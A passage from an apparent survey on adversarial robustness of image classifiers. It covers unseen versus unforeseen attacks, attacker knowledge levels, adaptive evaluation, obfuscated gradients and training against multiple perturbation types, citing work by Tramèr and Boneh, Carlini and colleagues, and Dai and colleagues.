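This makes it doubtful that StAdv is new to a model trained on LPIPS attacks. On CIFAR-10, one such model classified 64.5% of images correctly under StAdv, against 53.9% for a model trained on StAdv itself. On ImageNet-100, the StAdv-trained model did better, with 65.3% against 51.3% for the better LPIPS-trained model. So training on LPIPS attacks isn't equivalent to training on StAdv, but 11.60% surely understates what an LPIPS-trained defence has been prepared for.

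### Training images that resemble the test

Such resemblance can be measured for a related problem, robustness to corruptions. Corruptions are ordinary distortions such as blur, noise or fog, applied at random and not chosen to fool the model. The standard test, ImageNet-C, has 15 of them. Designers try to make models withstand corruptions by training them on randomly altered images, which is called augmentation, and they customarily leave the test corruptions out of the alterations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving them out is not enough to make them unseen.

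None of the training schemes included motion blur, yet models trained on geometric alterations did much better on blurred images than a model trained on clean ones. Colour alterations gave no gain. The schemes overlaid several altered copies of the same picture. Overlaying shifted copies makes a picture look blurred, so the models trained on geometric alterations had in effect trained on blur.

To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues defined a distance between a training scheme and a corruption. They describe each alteration t by f(t), the average change it makes to the last hidden layer of an image classifier. The distance is

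$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where A is a large sample of the alterations that the scheme produces and c runs over random instances of the corruption. The formula takes the closest alteration and not the average one. Mintun and colleagues chose this after training models on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was close to zero. A few look-alikes in the training set are therefore enough to make a test corruption familiar.

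They then took nine basic alterations, formed all 512 subsets, and trained a CIFAR-10 model on each. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness. For those 12, models trained on alterations that closely resembled a corruption tended to have lower error on it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure. They set the severities so that a model trained with only default augmentation did about as well on the new test as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

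| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the dissimilar corruptions (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| default augmentation only | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, beats default training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the ten dissimilar corruptions. It also falls behind AutoAugment on those ten, after leading it by almost six points on ImageNet-C. When Mintun and colleagues left out two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were within 0.2 points of default training. AugMix still beat default training by about three points, so some of its robustness seems to be general.

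Five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new test, with changes in error ranging from −3.4 to +1.1 points. This suggests that the test is not simply harder for robust models. Resemblance between the training pictures and the corruptions does not explain everything, however. A model trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training pictures in the style of artworks, lost 3.4 points even though those pictures look unlike any of the corruptions.

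This result should be applied to adversarial attacks with caution, because an attacker chooses the most damaging change, while a corruption is random. Training on images that resemble the test images may therefore help less against attacks than against corruptions, as with the noise-trained MNIST models of Goodfellow and colleagues. Still, an attack is clearly not new to a model just because it was left off the training list, so anyone who reports a result on an unseen attack should check whether the training images resemble the ones it produces.

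### How information about a test attack gets into a defence

A test attack most obviously enters the knowledge set when the defence is trained on it, which designers usually disclose. Other routes are easier to overlook. For example, Li and Ji found that CW did great damage to a defence trained on FGSM and RAND-FGSM, and then added DeepFool to the training because its attack patterns resemble those of CW. They didn't train on any CW images, but the CW result determined their choice of training attack. CW therefore belongs in the knowledge set, and the 81.7% in the last column of their results is not accuracy on an unseen attack.

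Choosing which version of a model to keep has a similar effect. A training run produces many checkpoints (saved copies of the model), and further training can make the model more robust to some attacks and less robust to others. Dai and colleagues trained LPIPS models for 200 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint every five. With more training, the average score over all test attacks generally rose, but the worst-case score fell because the models became weaker against elastic attacks, which warp the image. A designer who checks accuracy against elastic attacks before choosing a checkpoint will pick an earlier one and report a better worst-case score, without training on warped images. The same applies to every other setting the designer chooses, such as the weight of a regularisation penalty.

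Selecting a checkpoint on the test images is a different problem from selecting it on the test attacks. For their own comparison models, Dai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. If they measured that accuracy with the training attack, the selection fitted the model slightly to the test images but added no information about other attacks.

Mintun and colleagues propose the usual remedy from machine learning, which is to give designers one set of corruptions for making choices and keep a dissimilar set for the final score. ImageNet-C comes with extra corruptions for validation, but they are so similar to the test corruptions that tuning on them is close to tuning on the test set. An equivalent split for attacks would keep whole families apart, for example by letting designers tune on colour changes and scoring their defences on warps.

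A split between training and test attacks cannot remove what a defence's designers already know. Two of the three people behind perceptual adversarial training, Laidlaw and Feizi, had published the ReColor attack in 2019, a year before they tested their defence on it as an unseen attack. They had also run a study in which people judged whether attacked images looked different from the originals, using all five of the attacks in their ImageNet-100 test. LPIPS distances computed with the network AlexNet matched these judgements best, with a correlation of 0.94. They chose AlexNet for their test attacks because of this result. AlexNet also sets the bound in one of their two training methods, though they do not say that the study guided that choice. None of this is improper, since designers should know the published attacks. But the definition of a knowledge set covers information that the learning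 algorithm uses, so it leaves out what the designers had in mind when they invented the algorithm.

An attack can also become familiar to a whole field through repeated use. Several papers since 2019 have used StAdv and ReColor as the standard "unseen" attacks. Methods that do badly on them are less likely to be published, so the published methods have been selected partly for their performance on these two attacks, even if no team tuned on them.

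The last route is pretraining, where designers start from a model that someone else trained on a large collection of images. Such collections may contain fog, snow, heavy JPEG compression or odd colours, and few designers could list everything in them. Ordinary photographs show random snow rather than adversarially chosen snow, so they may teach a model little about an optimised snow attack. The overlap can be unintentional, and checking the designers' own training code will not reveal it. MultiRobustBench reports whether a defence used extra data, but its "% Attacks Seen" column does not account for what that data contains.

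### Unseen and unforeseen

An attack is unseen if a defence's designers did not train on it, and unforeseen if they did not know about it. StAdv was unseen but not unforeseen for perceptual adversarial training in 2020. The training used no StAdv images, but the attack had been public for two years and the defence's paper discusses it.

An attack can also resemble the training data even though the designer did not foresee it. For example, a designer who trains a model on overlaid, shifted pictures also prepares it for motion blur, even if they never considered that attack. This helps the defence, but it makes the result on motion blur a poor guide to how the model will perform against the next unforeseen attack.

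Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on the date. In their work on continual training, Dai and colleagues use K(t) for the set of attacks that a defender has discovered by time t. This set can only grow, because once an attack is published, every designer who reads the paper knows about it from then on.

For this reason, the attacks in a public test cannot stay unforeseen. When Kang and colleagues released ImageNet-UA in 2019, four of its six attacks were new, so no earlier defence could have taken them into account. They asked designers not to train on the benchmark's attacks. The attacks stay unseen as long as designers comply, but designers still know about them. By 2025, Dai and colleagues were training on the eight core attacks of the revised ImageNet-UA to imitate a defender who learns of new attacks after release. This use was legitimate because they were studying adaptation and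 not claiming a score on the benchmark, but it shows how quickly attacks meant to be unforeseen can become training data.

Keeping the test attacks secret slows the process but doesn't stop it, because every score the organisers return gives designers some information. A team that submits twenty versions and keeps the best has used the secret attacks to choose its defence, even without knowing what they are.

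It is easier to show that an attack was unforeseen when the defence is older. Mądry and colleagues published their PGD training method in 2017, before six of the nine attack types on MultiRobustBench existed in the form used there, so they could not have designed it with those six in mind. A defence from 2024 may have the same "% Attacks Seen" even though its designers knew about all nine from the start. A claim about unforeseen attacks therefore needs to give the date the designers last changed the defence and the date they could first have known of the attack.

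## What the attacker knows about the defence

So far, "knowledge" has meant what the defender knows about the test attacks. Much of the security literature uses nearly the same words for what the attacker knows about the defence. For example, *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models for tabular data, describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the model and a grey-box attacker as having partial knowledge.

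In a test "with full knowledge", the designers may have trained the defence on the test attacks, which makes the test easy, or the attacker may have known everything about the defence, which makes it hard. Both can be true of the same test. In the game that Dai and colleagues define, the attacker always has full knowledge of the model, whether the defender has full, partial or no knowledge of the attacks.

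### Where the attacker's levels come from

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017; first appeared in 2013) distinguishes two attackers who try to get malicious PDF files past a classifier. The attacker with perfect knowledge knows how the classifier represents a file, what type of classifier it is, and its trained parameters. The attacker with limited knowledge knows the representation and the type, but not the parameters or the training data. This attacker collects similar files, has the classifier label them, and attacks a substitute trained on those labels. With a substitute trained on only 100 files, attackers evaded the classifier almost as often as they did with perfect knowledge.

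Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, applied this scheme to detectors, which try to spot adversarial images and reject them. They credited their three levels to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper defines only two. The added level is zero knowledge, where the attacker is unaware of the detector. Biggio and Roli (2017) define zero knowledge differently in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field.

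| Level | Biggio and Roli: knowledge of the classifier | Carlini and Wagner: knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | training data, input features, learning algorithm and trained parameters | the detection method and the detector's parameters |
| Limited | the features and usually the type of algorithm, but not the training data or parameters | the method and how the designers trained the detector, but not the trained detector or its exact training data |
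| Zero | none of these in detail, but the attacker can query the system | not even that a detector exists |

Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker can query the defended system and adjust its inputs based on the answers, so it can adapt to a defence without seeing how it works. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker may know the classifier perfectly, but prepares images against the classifier alone. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, calls much the same attacker "gray-box". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) declined to redefine the terms again. They list the facts to state instead, which are more informative than any of the labels: whether the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness, and whether the attacker can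 query the model.

What the attacker and defender know about each other depends on who moves first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that a defender who moves second has an easy task, because they can just train on the attacks. If the defender moves first, as a white-box test assumes, the attacker can study the finished defence.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that an attacker will rarely know a classifier's exact parameters. Testing with perfect knowledge is still useful because it gives an upper bound on the damage. Carlini and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. They let a defence keep a small secret if its designers can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for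 each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### One attack at three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested a detector designed by Grosse and colleagues, and their results show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The detector is an MNIST classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner trained it on images from CW, their attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools a classifier.

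An attacker with zero knowledge of the defence ran CW on the unprotected classifier, and the detector caught 98.5% of the resulting images. An attacker with perfect knowledge ran CW on the protected classifier and succeeded every time. An attacker with limited knowledge attacked a copy trained on separate data, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

An attack with no cap on the size of the change should always succeed, so the size of the change is more informative than the 100% success rate. On average, CW needed an ℓ2 change of 2.05 to fool the unprotected classifier and 2.26 to fool the protected one, so the detector forced the attacker to make changes only about 10% larger. On the defender's side, this was a full-knowledge test throughout, because training used the same attack as the test, and only the model that the attacker targeted had changed.

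### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Calling a model robust within a threat model means claiming that no allowed change fools it. A single successful attack refutes this claim, but an attack can fail either because no such change exists or because the attack did not find it. Researchers have tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so these attacks may search badly when run unmodified on a new defence.

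Athalye and colleagues found that attacks often failed because they searched poorly. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples, an effect called obfuscated gradients. It may include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness that makes a single gradient misleading, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under each paper's threat model, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly.

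One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers built a special attack for encoded images, trained a CIFAR-10 model against it and reported 80% accuracy under that attack at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked the model by computing its output with the real encoding and its gradient with a smooth approximation. Accuracy fell to 30% at the same bound. They report a higher accuracy, 47%, for Mądry and colleagues' model, which has no encoding.

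In the designers' own results, adversarial images made for a different model lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well, so the full-access attack that left accuracy at 80% must have missed many adversarial examples.

The designers had adapted their attack to the encoding, but not well enough, so whether an attack is adaptive is partly a matter of degree. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with a detector that randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers vary. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a loss function that was hard to optimise and abandoned that design. They eventually defeated all ten detectors in their study, but a less persistent tester might have reported this one as fairly robust.

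Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against an attacker unaware of them. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues write that the pair regret not saying so explicitly, and they discourage others from citing the earlier paper to justify zero-knowledge tests.

### Four kinds of test

A defence can be tested against a kind of attack it was trained on or one it was not, and in either case the attack can be fixed or adaptive, which gives four kinds of test. Here, an attack is fixed if the tester prepares it without using the defended model, as in tests of language-model defences that replay stored prompts. It is adaptive if the tester optimises it against the defended model and redesigns the search where the defence obstructs it.

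| | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Family seen in training** | *Example:* CW images made for an unprotected classifier, shown to a detector trained on CW images. *A good score supports:* the defence handles ready-made images from a familiar attack. | *Example:* CW run on the protected classifier itself. *A good score supports:* the defence is robust within that family, up to the tested strength. |
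| **Family not seen in training** | *Example:* StAdv warps made for an undefended classifier, shown to an ℓ∞-trained model. *A good score supports:* the defence tolerates some unfamiliar changes that nobody has aimed at it. | *Example:* ℓ1 attacks optimised on an ℓ∞-trained model. *A good score supports:* robustness carries over to that family, up to the tested strength. |

A good score in the right-hand column is stronger evidence that a defence works, provided that the tester searched hard for attacks. A defence that fails against images made for another model will also fail against an attacker who studies it, so a bad score is more informative in the left-hand column, and the tester can stop there.

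### The worst attack for each image

Even a careful adaptive attack misses some adversarial examples, so testers usually run several attacks and have to combine the results. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend the same per-image worst case as the 2024 paper by Dai and colleagues, in which an image counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on three images:

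| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 67%, but an attacker who has both can fool the model on two images out of three. With f equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, A the set of attacks and n the number of images, the per-image worst case is

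$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a\in A} f(a(x))$$

Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to this figure in practice.

The figure's meaning depends on whether the attacks belong to the same family. If A and B both search within the same ℓ2 bound, image 1 was never robust, and A missed the change that B found. Taking the worse result corrects such misses, and adding attacks can only bring the estimate closer to the true value. If A makes ℓ2 changes and B warps the image, the figure measures accuracy against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. Adding another family broadens the threat model, so accuracy may fall even if the earlier estimate was correct.

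Carlini and colleagues therefore limit such comparisons to defences evaluated under the same threat model. They consider it meaningless to compare a defence built for ℓ∞ changes with one built for ℓ0 changes, where the attacker may alter only a limited number of input values. To compare two such defences, an evaluator has to state a threat model that includes both kinds of change and run every attack on both models.

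### Whether one test can replace another

An attack left out of training cannot replace an adaptive one, because a defence can obstruct an attack it was not trained on. Thermometer encoding removes the gradient for any attack that needs one, whether the attack shifts pixel values or warps the image. A model with such a defence could do well on eight unseen attack families only because it blocks their gradients, and the number of families would make the result look more convincing than it is. Held-out attacks that do not use gradients avoid this problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest rotating and shifting the image, because a tester can try all the angles and offsets.

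Testing with an algorithm left out of training is still a useful check for overfitting. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it was once the strongest known, because training has tuned the model against it. But the held-out attack has to search differently from the training attack. The basic iterative method, for instance, differs from PGD mainly in lacking a random starting point, so using both adds little.

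More recent work confirms that a fixed set of attacks can overstate robustness even when the tester runs it on the defended model. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with preset settings, with larger sets chosen from a pool. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack in the set found. On 13 models not used to choose the sets, their largest set gave ℓ2 accuracies averaging 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. On ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. They did not redesign their attacks for each defence, and all the attacks follow gradients. They acknowledge that their results are unreliable for defences that obfuscate gradients, where a tailored attack could lower accuracy much further.

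Conversely, an adaptive attack in one family cannot replace tests on other families, because the attacker adapts only within the stated threat model. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ attacks and measured 66.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 bound of 12. A model trained on ℓ1 attacks kept 51.7% accuracy at the same ℓ1 bound, so that bound is not impossibly large. The ℓ1-trained model had only 35.7% accuracy at the ℓ∞ bound. No ℓ∞ search, however thorough, would have revealed the first model's weakness to ℓ1 changes.

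Real attackers can adapt to a defence and switch to a different family of attack at the same time. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images because filters were analysing the text of emails. Filter makers responded by recognising known spam images and extracting the text from suspect ones, and the spammers then covered the images with noise. Testing a filter on reworded text spam would not have shown how it handled image spam, and testing it on stored image spam would not have shown how it handled the noise.

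Designers who claim robustness only within one bound need only test the defence with thorough adaptive attacks within that bound. If they present it as generally robust, Carlini and colleagues advise them to test it also on other kinds of change that they have not used in training.

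## Why robustness to one attack carries over to another, or does not

It is easy to predict that robustness will carry over only when the training attack can make every change that the test attack can make. A model's error under the test attack then can't exceed its error under the training attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, a model that withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 also withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.005. Most pairs of attacks overlap only in part, so whether robustness carries over depends on which image features the model relies on and whether the new attack can alter them.

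### Features that one attack can destroy and another cannot

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed an artificial task in which robustness to ℓ∞ changes rules out robustness to ℓ1 changes. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 input numbers, or features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
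- x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose d is 10,000, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95, so η is 0.02. Each of the features x₁ to x_d is almost pure noise, but their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change each feature by 2η, here 0.04, cannot turn a 1 into a −1, but an ℓ1 attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can apply the whole change to x₀ and flip it. A classifier that uses only the sum is more vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. The ℓ1 attacker can move the sum by at most 2, while the ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 10,000 features by 0.04 and move it by 400, typically from about 200 to about −200.

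Tramèr and Boneh consider two particular attacks and prove that no classifier can combine both sources of information.

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from each of x₁ to x_d. These features now have mean −yη, exactly as if the label were −y, while x₀ is unchanged.
2. The ℓ1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of size 2. Now x₀ looks as if the label were −y, while the other features are unchanged.
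3. Compare an example labelled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack with an example labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both, x₀ points to +1 and the other features point to −1. The two kinds of example have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.
4. Let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs, and p₋₊ the probability that it answers +1 when x₀ points to −1 and the other features to +1. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

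$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-}),\qquad A_\infty+A_1=1$$

The strongest attacks within the two bounds cause at least as many errors as these, so the average error over the two families is at least 50%, which is no better than that of a classifier that always answers +1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts of the image. They arrange the features in a grid, so that a shift can move x₀ to any of N positions. A model can then no longer read x₀ from a fixed position, and if it ignores all N positions, it has only the features that ℓ∞ noise destroys. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

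Both proofs work only if the attacks are strong enough to reverse the features completely. Tramèr and Boneh show that one model can withstand both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks under other settings of the same task. They acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorems prove that a conflict can exist but don't show whether one exists for photographs.

### A bound on the cost of an unforeseen attack

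In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask what would keep the loss from rising when the attack changes. They call the set of input changes available in training the source, S, and the set available to the attacker at test time the target, T. They call an attack unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more.

They divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over a threat model N is

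$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

For each image, it is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions, and V averages this over all images. Their theorem bounds the difference between the model's worst-case losses on T and S:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. For any image, the most damaging version in T and the most damaging version in S both belong to T, so their features are at most the maximum distance apart. Multiplying that distance by σ and ρ bounds the difference in loss, and averaging over images gives the theorem.

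A designer can't compute V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, which converts variation over S into an upper limit on variation over T. It must satisfy s(V(h,S)) ≥ V(h,T) for every feature extractor in the class and go to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, the designer can lower the bound by reducing variation over S alone.

If it doesn't exist, the bound gives no information. Dai and colleagues' example is a source that contains only the unaltered image. Variation over S is then zero for every feature extractor, while variation over T can be as large as you like. The same difficulty arises whenever a model's features can stay steady under the training attack but vary under the new one. This might happen when a model trained on ℓ∞ noise is attacked with warps.

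For linear feature extractors, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between ℓp attacks, provided the extractor does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. For instance, doubling an ℓ2 bound exactly doubles a linear extractor's variation. For neural networks they have only measurements, in which a straight line of modest slope was enough to bound target variation by source variation across 315 checkpoints of CIFAR-10 models. That comparison used only ℓp attacks, so it provides no evidence about warps or colour changes.

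The bound also limits only the increase in loss, not the loss itself, so a model that gives every image the same answer satisfies it. It applies to losses that change gradually with the model's output, so it does not directly cover accuracy, which changes abruptly when a prediction goes from right to wrong. Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

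### An attack that the learner can query but not describe

A designer who cannot specify the set of possible changes may still have an attacker to train against. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies how much this helps. The learner has no description of the perturbation set U and interacts with an attacker in one of three ways.

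- A perfect attack oracle takes any model and any labelled example, and either returns a permitted change that fools the model or confirms that none exists.
- An imperfect attack oracle is an ordinary attack algorithm, such as PGD, which may miss changes that would succeed.
- A live attacker attacks the model in use. Whenever it succeeds, the learner sees the altered example, obtains its true label and updates the model.

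With a perfect oracle, a class of models is learnable for every possible U exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some model in the class labels them all correctly. The simplest algorithm cycles through the training examples, uses the oracle to attack each one, and treats every successful attack as a mistake to learn from. The process ends because the number of mistakes is limited. If some model in the class withstands every change in U, the number of examples the algorithm needs is proportional to the Littlestone dimension, and the number of oracle calls is proportional to its square.

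Finite Littlestone dimension is a demanding condition that even very simple classifiers can fail to meet. Classifiers that label a real number according to whether it exceeds a cut-off have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing numbers closer to the cut-off.

The guarantees weaken as the learner's access to the attack becomes more limited. With an imperfect oracle, Montasser and colleagues guarantee low error only against future attacks from the same attacker, provided it does not adapt. With a live attacker, they bound the number of successful attacks, but their upper and lower bounds may differ exponentially.

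"Unknown" therefore means here that the learner has no formula for U, not that U is "unseen". The learner has queried an attacker that uses U, and in the game described earlier, querying an attack puts it in the knowledge set. None of these guarantees covers an attacker the learner has never encountered.

### Training on several attacks at once

An oracle for several attack families can simply call each family's oracle in turn. Practical methods do much the same with ordinary attacks. AVG attacks each training image with every family and minimises the average loss. MAX minimises only the highest of those losses, as if the attacker always picked the most effective family for that image.

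Tramèr and Boneh tested both on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and an ℓ1 bound of 2000/255.

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ (%) | Accuracy under ℓ1 (%) | Accuracy under the worse attack for each image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| AVG on both | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| MAX on both | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

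On CIFAR-10, the MAX model's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies add up to 128%, whereas on the artificial task no model's can add up to more than 100%. The MAX model loses only about five points on ℓ∞ and four on ℓ1 compared with the specialists, so the conflict between the two kinds of robustness is modest on these photographs at these attack strengths. Among the specialists, ℓ1 training gives considerable robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ∞ training gives little to ℓ1 attacks. Both multi-attack models reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised the data because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

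An evaluator can easily mistake an attack's failure to find adversarial examples for robustness that has carried over from training. On MNIST, an ℓ∞-trained model kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the model's answers and no gradients. The model's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the training bound. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few of them past 0.3, but there is no gradient to indicate which ones until they pass it. Mądry and colleagues had reported good ℓ2 accuracy for their own MNIST model. According to Tramèr and Boneh, later attacks showed that it was no more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes than an undefended model, and perhaps less.

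Training on all three ℓp families did not solve the problem. MNIST models trained and tested on a single family classified 91.1% of images correctly for ℓ∞, 78.5% for ℓ1 and 71.8% for ℓ2, but the MAX model, trained on all three, classified only 52.4% correctly under the worst of the three. It had learned the same thresholds, and the gradient-based attacks used in training missed its weaknesses.

An attacker can produce a new kind of attack by mixing families the defence was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh's affine attack divides the perturbation budget between two families. On a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp attacks does no more damage than using the stronger one alone, because the damage is an average of what each could do alone. Mixing noise with a rotation can do more damage than either alone. A CIFAR-10 model trained with MAX on ℓ∞ noise and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker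 had to choose between them and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, mixing lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

MSD, the method Maini, Wong and Kolter propose in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), combines the perturbation families within a single attack. At each step it computes an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ move and continues from whichever raises the loss most, so the attack can switch families between steps. The tests cover the norms used in training, so they measure robustness to known attacks, not unseen ones. MSD may also have faced a weaker test than AVG and MAX, the methods it is compared with. Maini, Wong and Kolter ran their attacks without restarts, believing that Tramèr and Boneh had done the same, but Tramèr and Boneh describe 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

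AVG and MAX need more computation with every attack family added. SAT avoids this by drawing one attack at random. Dai and colleagues' 2025 work on continual training compared the approaches on CIFAR-10, using ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks for both training and testing. Their random version drew one attack per batch and took 13 hours to train, against 52 for AVG and 61 for MAX. Average accuracy was about 54% for all three, but under the worst attack for each image, MAX scored 37.4%, compared with 30.4% for AVG and 30.8% for random drawing.

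There is less evidence on whether training on several attacks helps against others. Madaan, Shin and Hwang combine SAT with a network that learns to generate useful training noise. In the 2023 revision of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues report that this method scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version, against eight attacks it had not trained on. They report 21.4% for the best model trained on a single ℓp family, but their table gives 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained model with the same architecture, which makes the gain about five points rather than thirty. An ordinary ℓ∞-trained model reached 51.5% after training on a thousand times as many images, which were artificially generated.

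### Broader attacks and steadier outputs

Perceptual adversarial training uses a very broad training attack so that the changes it allows include those made by other attacks. A larger set of allowed changes includes more attacks but is also harder to learn. When Dai and colleagues (2022) raised the LPIPS bound from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy under StAdv rose from 5.8% to 64.5%, but its accuracy fell from 38.8% to 28.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 86.6% to 71.6% on unaltered images.

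Variation regularisation keeps the training attack and adds a penalty taken from the theory of expansion functions. For each image, the training loss becomes

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2$$

An attack algorithm searches for the two permitted versions of an image whose features are farthest apart, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the distance between them. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 training and λ = 1, accuracy against an attacker who could choose between ℓ2 and StAdv for each image rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. When the attacker could choose from a larger set (the training attack, stronger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, StAdv and ReColor), accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%. The improvement is large, but the model is still weak. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by three points here and by as many as 13 in another model.

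Some of these test attacks cause few errors beyond those the training attack causes. Adding ReColor to the training attack did not lower the accuracy of any of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, so ReColor fooled them only on images where the training attack also did. Good accuracy under ReColor is therefore weak evidence that such models' robustness transfers.

Adding the same penalty to perceptual training, at a training bound of 1, mostly improved robustness to the family of attacks used in training. Accuracy under LPA, the strong perceptual attack, rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, while accuracy under the worst of ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

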